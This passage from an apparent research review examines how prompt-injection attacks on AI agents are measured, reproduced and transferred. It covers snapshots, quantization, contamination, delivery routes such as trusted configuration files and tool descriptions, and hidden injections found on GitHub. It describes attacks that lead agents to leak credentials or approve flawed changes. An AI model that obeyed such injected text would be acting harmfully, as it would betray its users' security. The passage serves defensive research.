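He and colleagues looked for duplication more directly. They used a language model to identify the technique behind each injection, such as falsely telling the agent that the user's task is already finished. They then scored how well the techniques collected so far explained a set of unseen attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 and PISmith's stopped improving early in the search, even though both tools kept adding injections. When the researchers rewarded a tool for finding new techniques, its score reached about 0.60. A language model also did the scoring, so these scores have the usual weaknesses of language-model judges.

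Rewording an attack is still a useful test of whether its success depends on exact phrasing. Isbarov and colleagues tested two attacks, each through two delivery routes, against Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had Claude Opus 4.8 write ten paraphrases for each combination of attack and route, and every paraphrase had the same outcome as the original. This is evidence that the attacks are robust to rewording, but it covers only two distinct attacks.

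### Paired controls

A benign run shows only whether the attacker's text made a difference. Researchers test whether a particular feature of an attack matters by using paired controls, two tests that differ only in that feature. *ASPI*, for example, compares the ASR when an agent is asking for clarification with the ASR when it is carrying out a task. It does this separately for text that arrives through a tool and through the user's messages, so the delivery route doesn't affect the result.

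Isbarov and colleagues separated the effect of an attack's wording from that of its delivery route by running paired tests, with the same instruction placed either in the description of a proposed code change or in a configuration file that the agent trusts. In one pair, the attacker tried to steal a credential from Google's agent. The attack failed in all five runs on each of three Gemini models when the instruction was in the description, and succeeded in all five on each when it was in the configuration file. Since the model, workflow and instruction were the same, the route accounts for the difference.

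Testing seven models against two attacks through both routes gave 14 pairs of results. In ten pairs, only the configuration file worked, and in the other four, both routes did. The four ties don't show which route is more dangerous. If the route made no difference and the pairs were independent, all ten of the others would favour the same route only about 0.2% of the time (2 × 0.5^10). Fourteen pairs can give fairly strong evidence that the route matters, even though five runs of one attack are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. The 0.2% figure is somewhat too low, because several of the models come from the same company and every model faced the same two attacks.

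## Why can a published result fail to reproduce later?

Even a carefully measured success rate can fail to reproduce. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) examined 85 papers with LLM experiments from two 2024 conferences. They tried to rerun the 18 that used OpenAI models and seemed to come with complete code and data. Only five were complete enough to run, and of those, two reproduced partially and none fully.

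One of the five measured how often LLMs correctly translated Python programs into other languages, and reported 79.9%. Angermeir and colleagues reran the experiment 15 times and got a 95% interval of 45.6% to 55.3%. The paper named its model only as GPT-4, so they had to guess the snapshot and used gpt-4-0613. The gap may come from a different snapshot or from their rebuilt software environment, but the published details aren't enough to tell.

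These were software engineering studies, not studies of attacks on agents. But an agent test also depends on a model, the software around it, its settings and the test material, and any of these can change or go missing after publication.

### Which version of the model?

A public model name often covers several dated versions, or snapshots. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) checked how well security researchers identify the models they use. They examined 72 papers on LLMs and security from eight leading conferences in 2023 and 2024 for nine kinds of methodological mistake. Two reviewers judged each paper independently and then discussed their differences. A larger group settled the 25 hardest of the 648 judgements.

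The most common mistake was giving too little detail to identify the model. Fifty-three papers (73.6%) made this mistake in all of their work and another nine (12.5%) in part of it, and none of the 62 discussed it. Omitting even one applicable detail, such as the snapshot of a hosted model or the precision of a local one, counted as a mistake, so some of the 53 papers may have left out only one.

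In July 2025, Evertz and colleagues tested how much the model snapshot matters. They put a secret key in a model's system prompt, told the model to keep it confidential, and tried to extract it with 16 kinds of attack. An attack succeeded if the reply contained the key. They made about 1,000 attempts on each snapshot.

| Model name | Snapshots, oldest first | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1106, 0125 | 4.63%, 16.11% |
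| GPT-4 | 0314, 0613 | 9.56%, 8.05% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1106-preview, 0125-preview, 2024-04-09 | 1.81%, 2.13%, 2.31% |
| GPT-4o | 2024-05-13, 2024-08-06, 2024-11-20 | 1.01%, 0.10%, 0.20% |

The newer GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshot leaked the key more than three times as often as the older one. If the attempts were independent, the margin of error on that 11.5-point difference is about 2.6 points, so chance probably doesn't explain it. The 1.5-point difference between the GPT-4 snapshots is within its margin of error. All of these models are old and had no tools in this test, so their leak rates are a poor guide to how often a current agent would leak. But snapshots of a current model could also differ this much under the same name.

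The snapshot also matters when a language model judges the results. In another experiment, Evertz and colleagues used versions of GPT-4 to detect hateful posts. One version caught 82% of them and another caught 41%. If the judge in an attack study changed that much, the same recorded runs could give a very different success rate.

### Hosted models that change under the same name

Recording the snapshot helps only if its name keeps referring to the same system. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) contrasts hosted models with ordinary software. A CVE record can name the affected releases because a release doesn't change after publication. A hosted model's name refers to a service that combines model weights, hidden prompts, filters and serving software, and the provider can change any of them. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released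 an update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable and withdrew it within four days, without changing the model's name either time.

OpenAI's API can return a "system fingerprint", a code meant to help users notice configuration changes. Ristea and Mavroudis analysed 69,600 observations of this code across six model names over two months. None of the names, including dated snapshots, had a fingerprint stable enough to identify a single configuration.

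A new fingerprint doesn't necessarily mean new behaviour, however. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for changes in the output itself. Before a model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could choose, and some providers return the logarithms of the highest ones. The researchers sent each service the single letter "x" every hour, asked for one token and stored these values. The values fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared averages from two adjacent windows of 24 samples:

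*S* = average over tokens of |mean log probability in window 1 − mean log probability in window 2|

They reported a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Over more than four months, they tracked 189 endpoints (individual model services) at 10 providers and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights of such a model, but a company that hosts it can still change its precision, serving software or system prompt. Two hosting companies declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

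Chauvin and colleagues found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. This is compatible with the unstable fingerprints, because OpenAI may often change its infrastructure without affecting the output much. The high threshold would also miss small changes. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and it works only where a provider returns log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 23% of the endpoints that responded returned them.

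Providers eventually withdraw old models altogether. Five of the 18 studies that Angermeir and colleagues attempted relied on models that were no longer available.

### Precision in local models

Researchers can avoid unannounced updates by downloading a model and running it themselves, but they still need to record which files they used. In June 2024, Microsoft uploaded an improved version of its small Phi-3 model to Hugging Face under the existing name. Microsoft documented the change, and the commit identifier distinguishes the two versions.

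Many people also run a quantized copy of a model, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Evertz and colleagues repeated the secret-key test on three small open-weight models at several levels of precision, using files from Ollama and from a publisher called TheBloke. The table gives the attack success rate for some of these levels.

| Model and source | 2-bit | 4-bit | 8-bit | Not quantized |
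|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B, Ollama | 69.52% | 15.49% | 14.29% | 18.21% |
| CodeLlama 7B, TheBloke | 67.35% | 58.16% | 63.27% | 19.39% |
| Llama 2 7B, Ollama | 1.61% | 4.02% | 5.73% | 6.14% |
| Llama 2 7B, TheBloke | 13.88% | 29.59% | 6.64% | 11.22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama | 32.33% | 16.87% | 10.04% | 21.18% |

The two unquantized copies of CodeLlama had almost the same rate, but the 4-bit copies differed by more than 40 points. Describing the model only as "CodeLlama 7B, 4-bit" therefore doesn't give readers enough detail to reproduce a result.

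Evertz and colleagues observe that the most heavily quantized models seem more vulnerable. That holds for CodeLlama and Llama 3.1, but Ollama's copy of Llama 2 leaked least at 2 bits. Heavy quantization may have left it less able to follow any instruction, including the attacker's. Hong, Wu and colleagues (*SoK*, 2025) found in jailbreak tests that a low success rate can reflect a model's failure to carry out the altered request rather than better safety. A reader who doesn't know the precision therefore can't correct for it by assuming that the published rate is too high or too low.

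### Dependencies, patches and default settings

Problems with dependency versions affected six of the 18 studies that Angermeir and colleagues tried to rerun. In one, the code called functions that newer versions of its libraries no longer supported properly, and installing older versions fixed this. In others, the required packages conflicted with each other.

Changes in dependencies can also alter a result even when the software still runs. *ExploitBench* warns that a vulnerability may manifest differently as dependencies change, which is why it has a dated package archive.

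An archive cannot preserve the behaviour of an outside service. Between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC on 24 September 2025, OpenAI began rejecting requests sent through OpenRouter that asked its GPT-4.1 models for fewer than 16 tokens. This blocked the one-token requests that Chauvin and colleagues used for monitoring, although OpenAI's own API still accepted them.

If a paper names the agent but not the release, a later tester may install a newer version that fixes the vulnerability and wrongly conclude that the original finding was false.

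A changed setting is harder to notice because the version number may still be correct. Lv and colleagues describe a weakness in Aider's Architect mode, where one model plans a change and passes the plan to a second model that edits the code. A tester who used a mode without this handover could not reproduce the weakness. "Default settings" is also an incomplete description because defaults can differ between releases. When Angermeir and colleagues reran one study, they found no explanation of how to switch on the method being evaluated, so they assumed that they should enable all of its options.

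### Missing test material

Of the 85 papers that Angermeir and colleagues examined, 35 shared no code or data, and another 15 shared too little to be usable. Eight identified the model only by a phrase such as "ChatGPT" or "LLM". Six of the 18 that looked complete lacked necessary pieces, such as individual scripts.

Security researchers sometimes leave out material on purpose. Liang and colleagues released their test environments and scoring code but kept reusable payload text out of the paper. Without the original wording, a tester has to write a new injection. The new wording may be the reason if the attack fails, and a successful attack confirms that the agent is vulnerable but not that the published attack had the reported success rate.

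### When the model already knows the flaw

Contamination means that a model's training data included the test material or the answers. It mainly affects studies in which an AI system has to find or exploit a known vulnerability, because the advisory, the patch and even a working exploit may have been public for years. The system's success rate then partly measures memorization and may not hold for new flaws. A rerun with a newer model may also score higher simply because that model's training data includes the published cases.

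Evertz and colleagues measured the effect under controlled conditions by training CodeT5+, a small code model, to recognise vulnerable functions and adding part of the test set to its training data. Adding 20% of the test set raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.08 to 0.11. Adding larger shares raised the score almost in proportion.

Outsiders can't inspect the training data of most hosted models, so researchers have to look for contamination indirectly. Liang and colleagues did this with their 20 altered AgentXploit-Bench cases, which kept the flaw but had new names and file locations and no comments. Their analyzer, running on gpt-5.1-codex, searched the original and altered code for the known attack path three times each.

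| Result of the paired searches | Pairs, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Found in both versions | 39 |
| Found only in the original | 4 |
| Found only in the altered copy | 2 |
| Found in neither | 15 |

Recovery fell from 43 of 60 (71.7%) to 41 of 60 (68.3%), a difference that chance could easily produce. The analyzer evidently did not rely much on familiar names and file locations. But the altered code still did the same things in the same order, so the model could have recognised the project from its behaviour or recalled the general form of the flaw. Liang and colleagues did not test deeper restructuring. They also point out that AgentXploit and its rival Codex used the same model, so both had access to whatever the model had memorised, though one may have made better use of it.

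As a different control, Lv and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the 20 known OpenClaw vulnerabilities without AgentLens, their auditing system. The model had found 15 with AgentLens, but found only 0, 2 and 2 in three runs without it. This makes it unlikely that the model could simply list the vulnerabilities from memory. However, AgentLens gives the model a map of the agent's components and their suspected weaknesses, which might be enough to prompt recall of a partly memorized advisory. The control can't distinguish that kind of recall from real analysis.

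Evertz and colleagues tested directly for memorised text. They gave seven models the first half of each of 100 commit messages and 100 functions from PrimeVul, a public collection of vulnerabilities, along with each project's name and commit identifier. No model completed any of them, even approximately. However, a model can learn that a certain project once had a path traversal flaw without being able to output the project's code. Evertz and colleagues recommend test cases that became public after the model's training data ends. This control is stronger, but it rules out most of the published attacks that a reproduction study would use.

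### Exact replay and matching a rate

A test on pinned local software can be repeated exactly because the code, dependencies and starting data are the same. A test that uses a hosted model isn't guaranteed to repeat exactly. Liang and colleagues say others can rebuild their environments and scoring exactly, but should expect to match the distribution of results rather than individual runs.

Part of the variation is deliberate. A model usually chooses each token at random, with probabilities that depend on a setting called temperature:

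probability of token *i* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) ÷ sum over all tokens *j* of exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

Here *z* is the model's raw score for a token and *T* is the temperature. As *T* approaches zero, almost all the probability goes to the token with the highest score.

A low temperature doesn't remove all the variation, because the model's scores for possible next tokens also fluctuate. Chauvin and colleagues explain that a provider processes many customers' requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the calculation. Successive requests may also run on different hardware. In an agent, one different token can change which tool it calls, and every later step can differ as a result. Someone running a model locally can fix the hardware, the batch and the random seed to get much closer to an exact replay.

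Researchers using a hosted model can still replay the harness exactly if they save the model's replies. In the document example, they could feed the saved request for the outside file back into the pinned harness. The faulty tool should open the file every time, which would confirm the coding error. To measure how often the model makes that request, they would have to call the model again repeatedly.

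Angermeir and colleagues compared rates by repeating each study up to 30 times, within a budget of $500. They judged a published figure likely to be reproducible if it fell inside the 95% interval of the new results. This test is easy to pass when the results are widely scattered. In one study, GPT-3.5's precision at detecting vulnerable code ranged from 50% to 82% over 30 runs with the same settings. The published figure of 75.2% fell inside the interval, but many other figures would have too. A later team can make a much better comparison if the original paper reports the spread of its results as well as the average.

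### What to record

Hong and colleagues, who reviewed 272 studies of prompt security, argue that an attack success rate is specific to the combination of model, attack, defence, test cases and judge used. They found, for example, that changing the description of the requested behaviour could change a judge's verdict on the same output. For agents, the combination also includes tools, permissions and the surrounding software. The following list combines recommendations from Hong, Evertz, Liang and their colleagues, and adds what an agent test needs.

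| Part of the test | What to record |
|---|---|
| Hosted model | Full dated identifier, provider, API or web interface, dates of access, any fingerprint returned |
| Local model | Source, commit, precision, further training, and the version of the software that runs it |
| Model settings | Temperature, other sampling settings, random seed, context and output limits |
| Agent | Exact release or commit, any changes to the code, and the value of every setting, including defaults |
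| Tools and permissions | Tool-server versions, accounts, sandbox and network rules, approval settings |
| Environment | Operating-system image, locked list of dependencies, hardware |
| Task and attack | System prompt, user request, advisory identifier, delivery route, payload or how to request it |
| Budget | Attempts per case, limits on time, steps and tokens |
| Verifier | Code of the check, or the judge's exact model, instructions and input |
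| Results | Every run, with model replies, tool calls, verdict and reason for stopping |

Exporting the settings from the running system is safest, since a list written from memory will probably omit the defaults. A saved container image is also more dependable than installation instructions, because following the instructions a year later may install different packages.

### What artifact review requires and finds

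Many computing conferences let authors submit their code and data, known as an artifact, for a separate review. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) has three main types of badge for papers that pass. "Available" means the authors have archived the material permanently. "Evaluated" means reviewers have checked that it is documented, consistent, complete and able to run. This badge has two levels, and "reusable" is the higher one. "Results validated" means a separate study has confirmed the findings. The ACM leaves the details of the review to each conference.

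The artifact appendix to *Chasing Shadows*, an example of what reviewers receive, links to a permanent archive, lists the hardware and accounts needed, and matches each main claim to an experiment, with the time required and the expected result. Two of the experiments take four or five days on specialised processors, so the authors also supply smaller versions, which show that the code works but don't reproduce the published figures. The appendix warns that results from hosted models may vary slightly.

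Angermeir and colleagues checked 16 papers with the "reusable" badge about a year after the papers were reviewed. Eight didn't meet the requirements: four had incomplete material, three didn't work and one lacked adequate documentation. Some of the material had probably stopped working since the review and some may have been deficient from the start, but the researchers couldn't tell which. They also found no sign that papers with a badge, or papers that named an exact model version, reproduced better than others. Only five studies could be run, so they could easily have missed a real benefit.

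## Do the failures found extend beyond the software tested?

A reproduction shows that an attack works on one combination of model, agent software, settings and delivery route. Most people who read about it use a different one. They may run the same agent software with a different model, the same model with different agent software, or a later version of either. They may host their code on GitLab when the researchers used GitHub, or worry about a malicious email when the researchers hid the attack in a tool's description. An attack can still work after one of these changes and fail after another, so the most informative tests change one thing at a time.

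### One application in two frameworks

In 2025, Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, built the same investment assistant in two frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen. Both versions had three cooperating agents and the same instructions, language models and tools. The team tried nine attacks on each, including extracting the agents' instructions and stealing a cloud credential. It concluded that most of the flaws are largely independent of the framework and come from insecure design, misconfiguration and unsafe tools.

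Two of the nine attacks exploit coding errors in a tool, a database query open to SQL injection and a missing check on whose records a user may read. Both versions of the assistant used the same tools, so these attacks could hardly have worked on one and failed on the other. This confirms that a flaw in a tool remains when the tool is used in another framework, but it doesn't test the frameworks themselves. For attacks that depend on the model's cooperation, Unit 42 sometimes wrote different text for each framework, because CrewAI agents delegate tasks to one another while AutoGen agents hand over control. In those cases, the same kind of attack worked on both frameworks, but the exact payload didn't carry over.

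An attack that works in both frameworks may still succeed more often in one than in the other. Nguyen and Husain (2025) compared the success rates in *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI*. They used five models, all since superseded, because Unit 42 had tested only GPT-4o, and they built an imitation of a university's information system in both frameworks. They tried each of 13 attacks once on every combination of model and framework, for a total of 130 runs. The table shows how many attacks succeeded.

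| Model | AutoGen, of 13 | CrewAI, of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 8 |
| Grok 2 | 5 | 11 |
| Nova Pro | 5 | 9 |
| Total | 31 of 65 | 45 of 65 |

All 31 attacks that succeeded on AutoGen also succeeded on CrewAI with the same model. Another 14 succeeded only on CrewAI, and 20 failed on both. Of the 45 attacks that succeeded on CrewAI, 31 (69%) also succeeded on AutoGen. Grok 2 and Nova Pro account for 10 of the 14 differences, and the other three models account for one or two each.

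Chance may explain a few of the 14 differences, though it would rarely push them all in the same direction. The scoring is a bigger concern. Nguyen and Husain counted an attack as rejected if the agent made no progress, even when it had got stuck passing the task around, which happened mostly with Nova Pro. On CrewAI, Grok 2 answered two attacks with invented output, and they counted both as successful attacks. One of the 13 "attacks" was a baseline request for legitimate student data. Nguyen and Husain credit AutoGen's better result to its explicit handovers, which pass on the whole conversation, whereas CrewAI's central agent often summarises a request before delegating it. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing either feature.

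*LoopTrap*, the study of attacks that keep an agent working too long, repeats its tests on LangChain and LangGraph with the same eight models, tasks and step limit. It shows the results in a bar chart but draws no conclusion from them in the text. The comparison is narrower than it looks because the same developers make both frameworks. LoopTrap also tailors its attack text to each target, so similar results in both frameworks would show that the method carries over, but not that any single payload does.

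### Four harnesses crossed with five models

*AgentS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test that separates the effects of the harness and the model more cleanly. It ran every combination of four harnesses (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw) and five models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, MiniMax-M3 and Qwen3.7-Plus) once on the same 328 attack cases. The researchers kept the user's task, the core of the payload and the verifier's rules the same, and adapted only what each harness needed to run, such as folder locations.

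The agents attempted or carried out something unsafe in 4,461 of the 6,560 runs (68.0%). Some of the remaining agents never met the attack, so Zhou and colleagues also calculated a conditional rate:

conditional ASR = unsafe runs ÷ (unsafe runs + explicit refusals + other safe runs in which the agent demonstrably met the payload)

This rate ranged from 58.0% to 93.7% across the 20 combinations of model and harness. Qwen3.7-Plus had the lowest rate in all four harnesses, so the safest model in this test didn't depend on the harness. The safest harness did depend on the model. OpenClaw had the lowest rate with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiniMax-M3 and Qwen3.7-Plus, and Hermes had the lowest with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of the harness rankings might change in a repeat, because each case ran just once and some differences were small. Qwen3.7-Plus, for example, varied only from 58.0% in OpenClaw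 to 63.9% in Codex.

The high rates were also measured on these particular cases. *HarnessSafe* (2026) also has 328 cases, but they are different ones, which test attacks that persist in an agent's memory, skills, tools and saved files. It reports a conditional attack success rate of 1.3% for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.0% for Codex with GPT-5.6-Sol and 13.4% for Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Claude Code and Codex appear in both studies, and their rates are many times lower in *HarnessSafe*. The two studies used different attacks, models and scoring rules, so the gap can't be traced to any one of these. *HarnessSafe* also can't show which harness is safest, because the model changes along with the harness.

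### One attack on many models

Isbarov and colleagues tested nine models in live GitHub workflows. They ran each provider's models in that provider's own agent, so only comparisons between models from the same provider hold the agent fixed. The table counts successful attacks, excluding the attack that only runs up costs.

| Model | Instruction in a proposed change or issue | Instruction in a configuration file |
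|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

The two configuration-file attacks worked on seven of the nine models. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both attacks in workflows where other models from the same companies failed. The harness in these workflows loaded the attacker's file as a trusted instruction whichever model was running, so the difference in results came from the model. However, five failed runs can't rule out an occasional success, and Claude Opus 4.7 complied in at least one run of a different attack, which makes an agent do unnecessary paid work.

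*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports far more attacks, from a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. They changed only the model and kept each attack's scenario and wording the same.

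The rerun attacks succeeded 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B, 51% on Nova 1 Premier and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. These rates are much higher than those in the competition because every attack in the set had already succeeded against at least one model. They indicate how often proven attacks transfer to other models, not how often an attacker's first try would work.

Attacks that worked on the strongest models often worked on other models too, but attacks that worked on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

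These percentages would fall short of 100% even for a perfectly transferable attack, because many attacks failed when the researchers reran them on the model where they had first worked. Participants could also adapt an attack from one model to the next, which may make attacks seem to transfer more readily on their own than they do. And the threat model favors the attacker, who saw the agent's earlier conversation and knew the exact action to aim for.

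Hofer and colleagues (June 2026) studied a different kind of attack, which uses a model's internal gradients to choose the tokens placed around the attacker's request. Most of the resulting text looks like nonsense. This method requires the model's weights, so it matters in practice whether an attacker could develop the text on a small open model and use it on a closed one. The researchers developed injections on Qwen3-4B, selected cases that worked there, and tried them unchanged on seven other models.

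| Target model | Success, text made for one task | Success, text made for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The attacks kept much of their strength within the Qwen family but lost nearly all of it on other models. GPT-5 may still have the underlying weakness, since plain-language attacks succeeded almost 5% of the time when Hofer and colleagues searched for them directly against it. Attack text meant to work on any task never succeeded on GPT-5 in the travel tasks, which were kept out of the search, whereas on Qwen3-4B such text did almost as well in those tasks as in the others.

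Both studies suggest that when someone reproduces an attack on a small open model to save money, success is weak evidence that the attack works on a leading closed model. If the attack fails to transfer, that is also weak evidence that the closed model is safe.

### Later versions

In the competition data, the rerun attacks also succeeded less often on the newer of two generations of one model line, with a rate of 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is slightly unfair to the older model, because some of the attacks were chosen because they had beaten it. The researchers took at most nine attacks per model from each of 41 scenarios, so at most 369 of the 2,679 attacks (14%) were chosen for this reason. Even if all of those worked on the older model and none on the newer one, they would explain only 14 of the 29 percentage points between the two rates. The newer model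 is therefore most likely harder to attack in this way.

GPT-5.4 resisted the two configuration-file attacks that succeeded against GPT-5, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed both, so a later release doesn't guarantee a fix. Settings can also change the results within one model generation. With step-by-step thinking switched off, 35% of the rerun attacks succeeded against Kimi K2, compared with 30% with it on.

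Results for the surrounding software can go out of date as developers fix old flaws or introduce new ones. Isbarov and colleagues told the affected providers about their attacks and note that any of the results may have changed since. They add that each new way of configuring an agent may also give attackers a new route. Rerunning the old attacks on a new release would detect the fixes but miss the new routes.

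### Other platforms and other settings

The configuration-file attacks require only that a step in the workflow place an outsider's file where the agent loads it as a trusted instruction. This condition isn't specific to GitHub, so Isbarov and colleagues moved two attacks on Anthropic's Claude Code to GitLab and Hugging Face. They had to adapt the scenarios to each platform but kept the attacker's goal and the scoring method, and they ran each version five times.

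| Attack and location of the instruction | GitHub | GitLab | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a flawed change, configuration file | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Approve a flawed change, description | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Leak a credential, configuration file | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Leak a credential, description | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The configuration file worked on all three platforms, as the shared condition implied. That condition didn't account for the result for descriptions on Hugging Face, where the credential attack worked every time, though it failed every time elsewhere. Isbarov and colleagues suggest that the Hugging Face agent may give a description the same authority as a configuration file, but they didn't inspect the agent. They claim only that these two attacks transfer to the workflows they tested, and results from one agent and two attacks can't support a claim about automated workflows in general.

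Settings on a single platform can matter just as much. Without extra defences, all nine attacks that arrived through pull requests worked on GitHub. A one-line setting that stops the workflow from storing its credential on the machine cut this to six, and the agents still completed all five ordinary reviews. When the researchers also restricted the agent's tools and removed text files that can carry trusted instructions, only two attacks worked, but the agents failed to complete one ordinary review. Two projects could therefore run the same release of the same agent and get very different results from the same attacks.

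### The same text by a different route

Most tests of indirect injection put the attacker's text in a tool's output. An attacker who publishes a tool can also put it in the tool's description, which the model reads before deciding which tool to use. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) compares the two locations. Thirteen models ran AgentDojo's simulated tasks with the same text in one location or the other, and with the same harness, task and definition of success.

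The average success rates across all the models were similar for the two routes, at 37.5% through the output and 31.5% through the description, but individual models varied widely. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through the output and 74.6% through the description, while those on GPT-4.1 succeeded 54.9% and 6.8% of the time, respectively.

Sakib and colleagues then compared every pair of models. Thirteen models make 78 pairs, and in 35 of them (44.9%) the model that looked safer through one route looked less safe through the other. Two completely unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of the pairs. A standard measure of agreement, Kendall's tau, makes the comparison easier to read:

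tau = (pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) ÷ all pairs = (43 − 35) ÷ 78 ≈ 0.10

A value of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relationship. Knowing which of two models is safer against text in a tool's output therefore barely helps in guessing which is safer against the same text in a tool's description.

The GPT-5.4 results show that testing only one attack route can be badly misleading. None of the 403 attack attempts through a tool's output succeeded, which by the usual calculation puts the upper limit on the success rate below 1%. The same text succeeded 29.4% of the time on average when placed in the tool's description, so that limit is a sound estimate only for attacks through the output.

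Such large hidden risks were unusual. Testing only the output understated a model's worse result by an average of 9.1 percentage points but a median of 1.4, because Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 account for most of the average. A model's weaker route also tended to be the same across kinds of task. When the researchers predicted it from three groups of tasks, they were right about the fourth 76.9% of the time (confidence interval 59.6% to 92.3%). The study covers two routes and mainly one style of payload, so other payloads could produce different rankings.

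A defence may also protect only the route on which its developers tested it. On banking tasks with three models, repeating the user's request to the model reduced the success rate of attacks through the output from 18.1% to 10.4%, but the rate for attacks through the description went from 51.1% to 54.6%. A filter that withholds tools from the model stopped the attacks on both routes, but the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed fell from 64.6% to 27.1%.

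Zhou and colleagues found that attack success also depended on the route in agents with working tools. Instructions hidden in otherwise ordinary content had a conditional success rate of 98.7% when they came in a skill and 46.5% when they came from a tool service. Part of that gap may come from differences between the tasks, so the researchers also compared 66 cases in groups that shared the same task, method of persuasion and intended harm. Within a group, the success rate for a given agent differed by an average of 40.6 percentage points between routes. Since each case ran once, changing the route changed the outcome in roughly four comparisons out of ten. Ordinary variation between runs must account for some of those changes.

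### What people attempt on public repositories

All of these attacks came from researchers or competitors. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) looked for attacks that other people had left on GitHub. It examined 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but that an agent receives. About 95 million of these items are all the public issues and pull requests created from June to September 2026. The rest came from a less complete archive of GitHub.

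Nakibly and Babo extracted all the hidden text, had two language models sort it, and checked the remaining items by hand. Searching for typical attack phrases would not have worked, because in a trial on one month of data, 116 of 123 matches were false alarms, mostly coincidental wording or people discussing prompt injection.

They found 2,281 hidden messages addressed to AI agents, and only 43 were attacks on someone else's agent:

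142.7 million ÷ 43 ≈ one attack per 3.3 million items

About two thirds of the messages came from projects coordinating their own agents. Most of the others restricted what outside agents could do or told a team's own reviewing agent how to write. Few of the messages were attacks, but more than half of those targeted the agents that maintainers use to sort issues, review changes or run automated checks. One in five attacks named the target's real tools or output fields, so the attacker had evidently studied the project first.

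Nakibly and Babo tested whether the attacks could work by replaying all 43 offline on five models that stood in for the targeted agents. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, or about eight. None succeeded after the researchers removed the hidden comments. The replays tested the models' responses but not the permissions of the real projects, so they don't show that eight projects suffered harm.

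The figure of one in 3.3 million measures how often people try hidden attacks, not how many agents are vulnerable to them, and it excludes attacks written in plain sight. The scan by Wang and colleagues measured how many projects are open to attack, whether or not anyone has tried, and found about 37 exploitable flaws per thousand agent workflows. The two figures are compatible because attempts can be very rare while exposed projects are fairly common. Attempts could also multiply quickly without any change in the software.

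### How far a shared cause can take the argument

One reason to expect these failures in most agents is that models can't reliably separate instructions from data, so any agent that reads outside content has this weakness, whoever wrote its harness. The harness can also make the weakness worse. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026), an analysis of 12 harnesses including Claude Code and Codex, describes attacks in which a harness moves an attacker's text into a more trusted part of the prompt, or keeps it after the session it came from has ended. The configuration-file attacks work in much the same way.

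The test results fit this explanation. Each of the 13 models in the competition was vulnerable to some attacks, as were the agents of all four providers that Isbarov and colleagues tested. One participant in the competition wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together succeeded against nine models across 21 of the 41 scenarios. So many separately developed products would be unlikely to fail in such similar ways if each had only its own isolated mistake.

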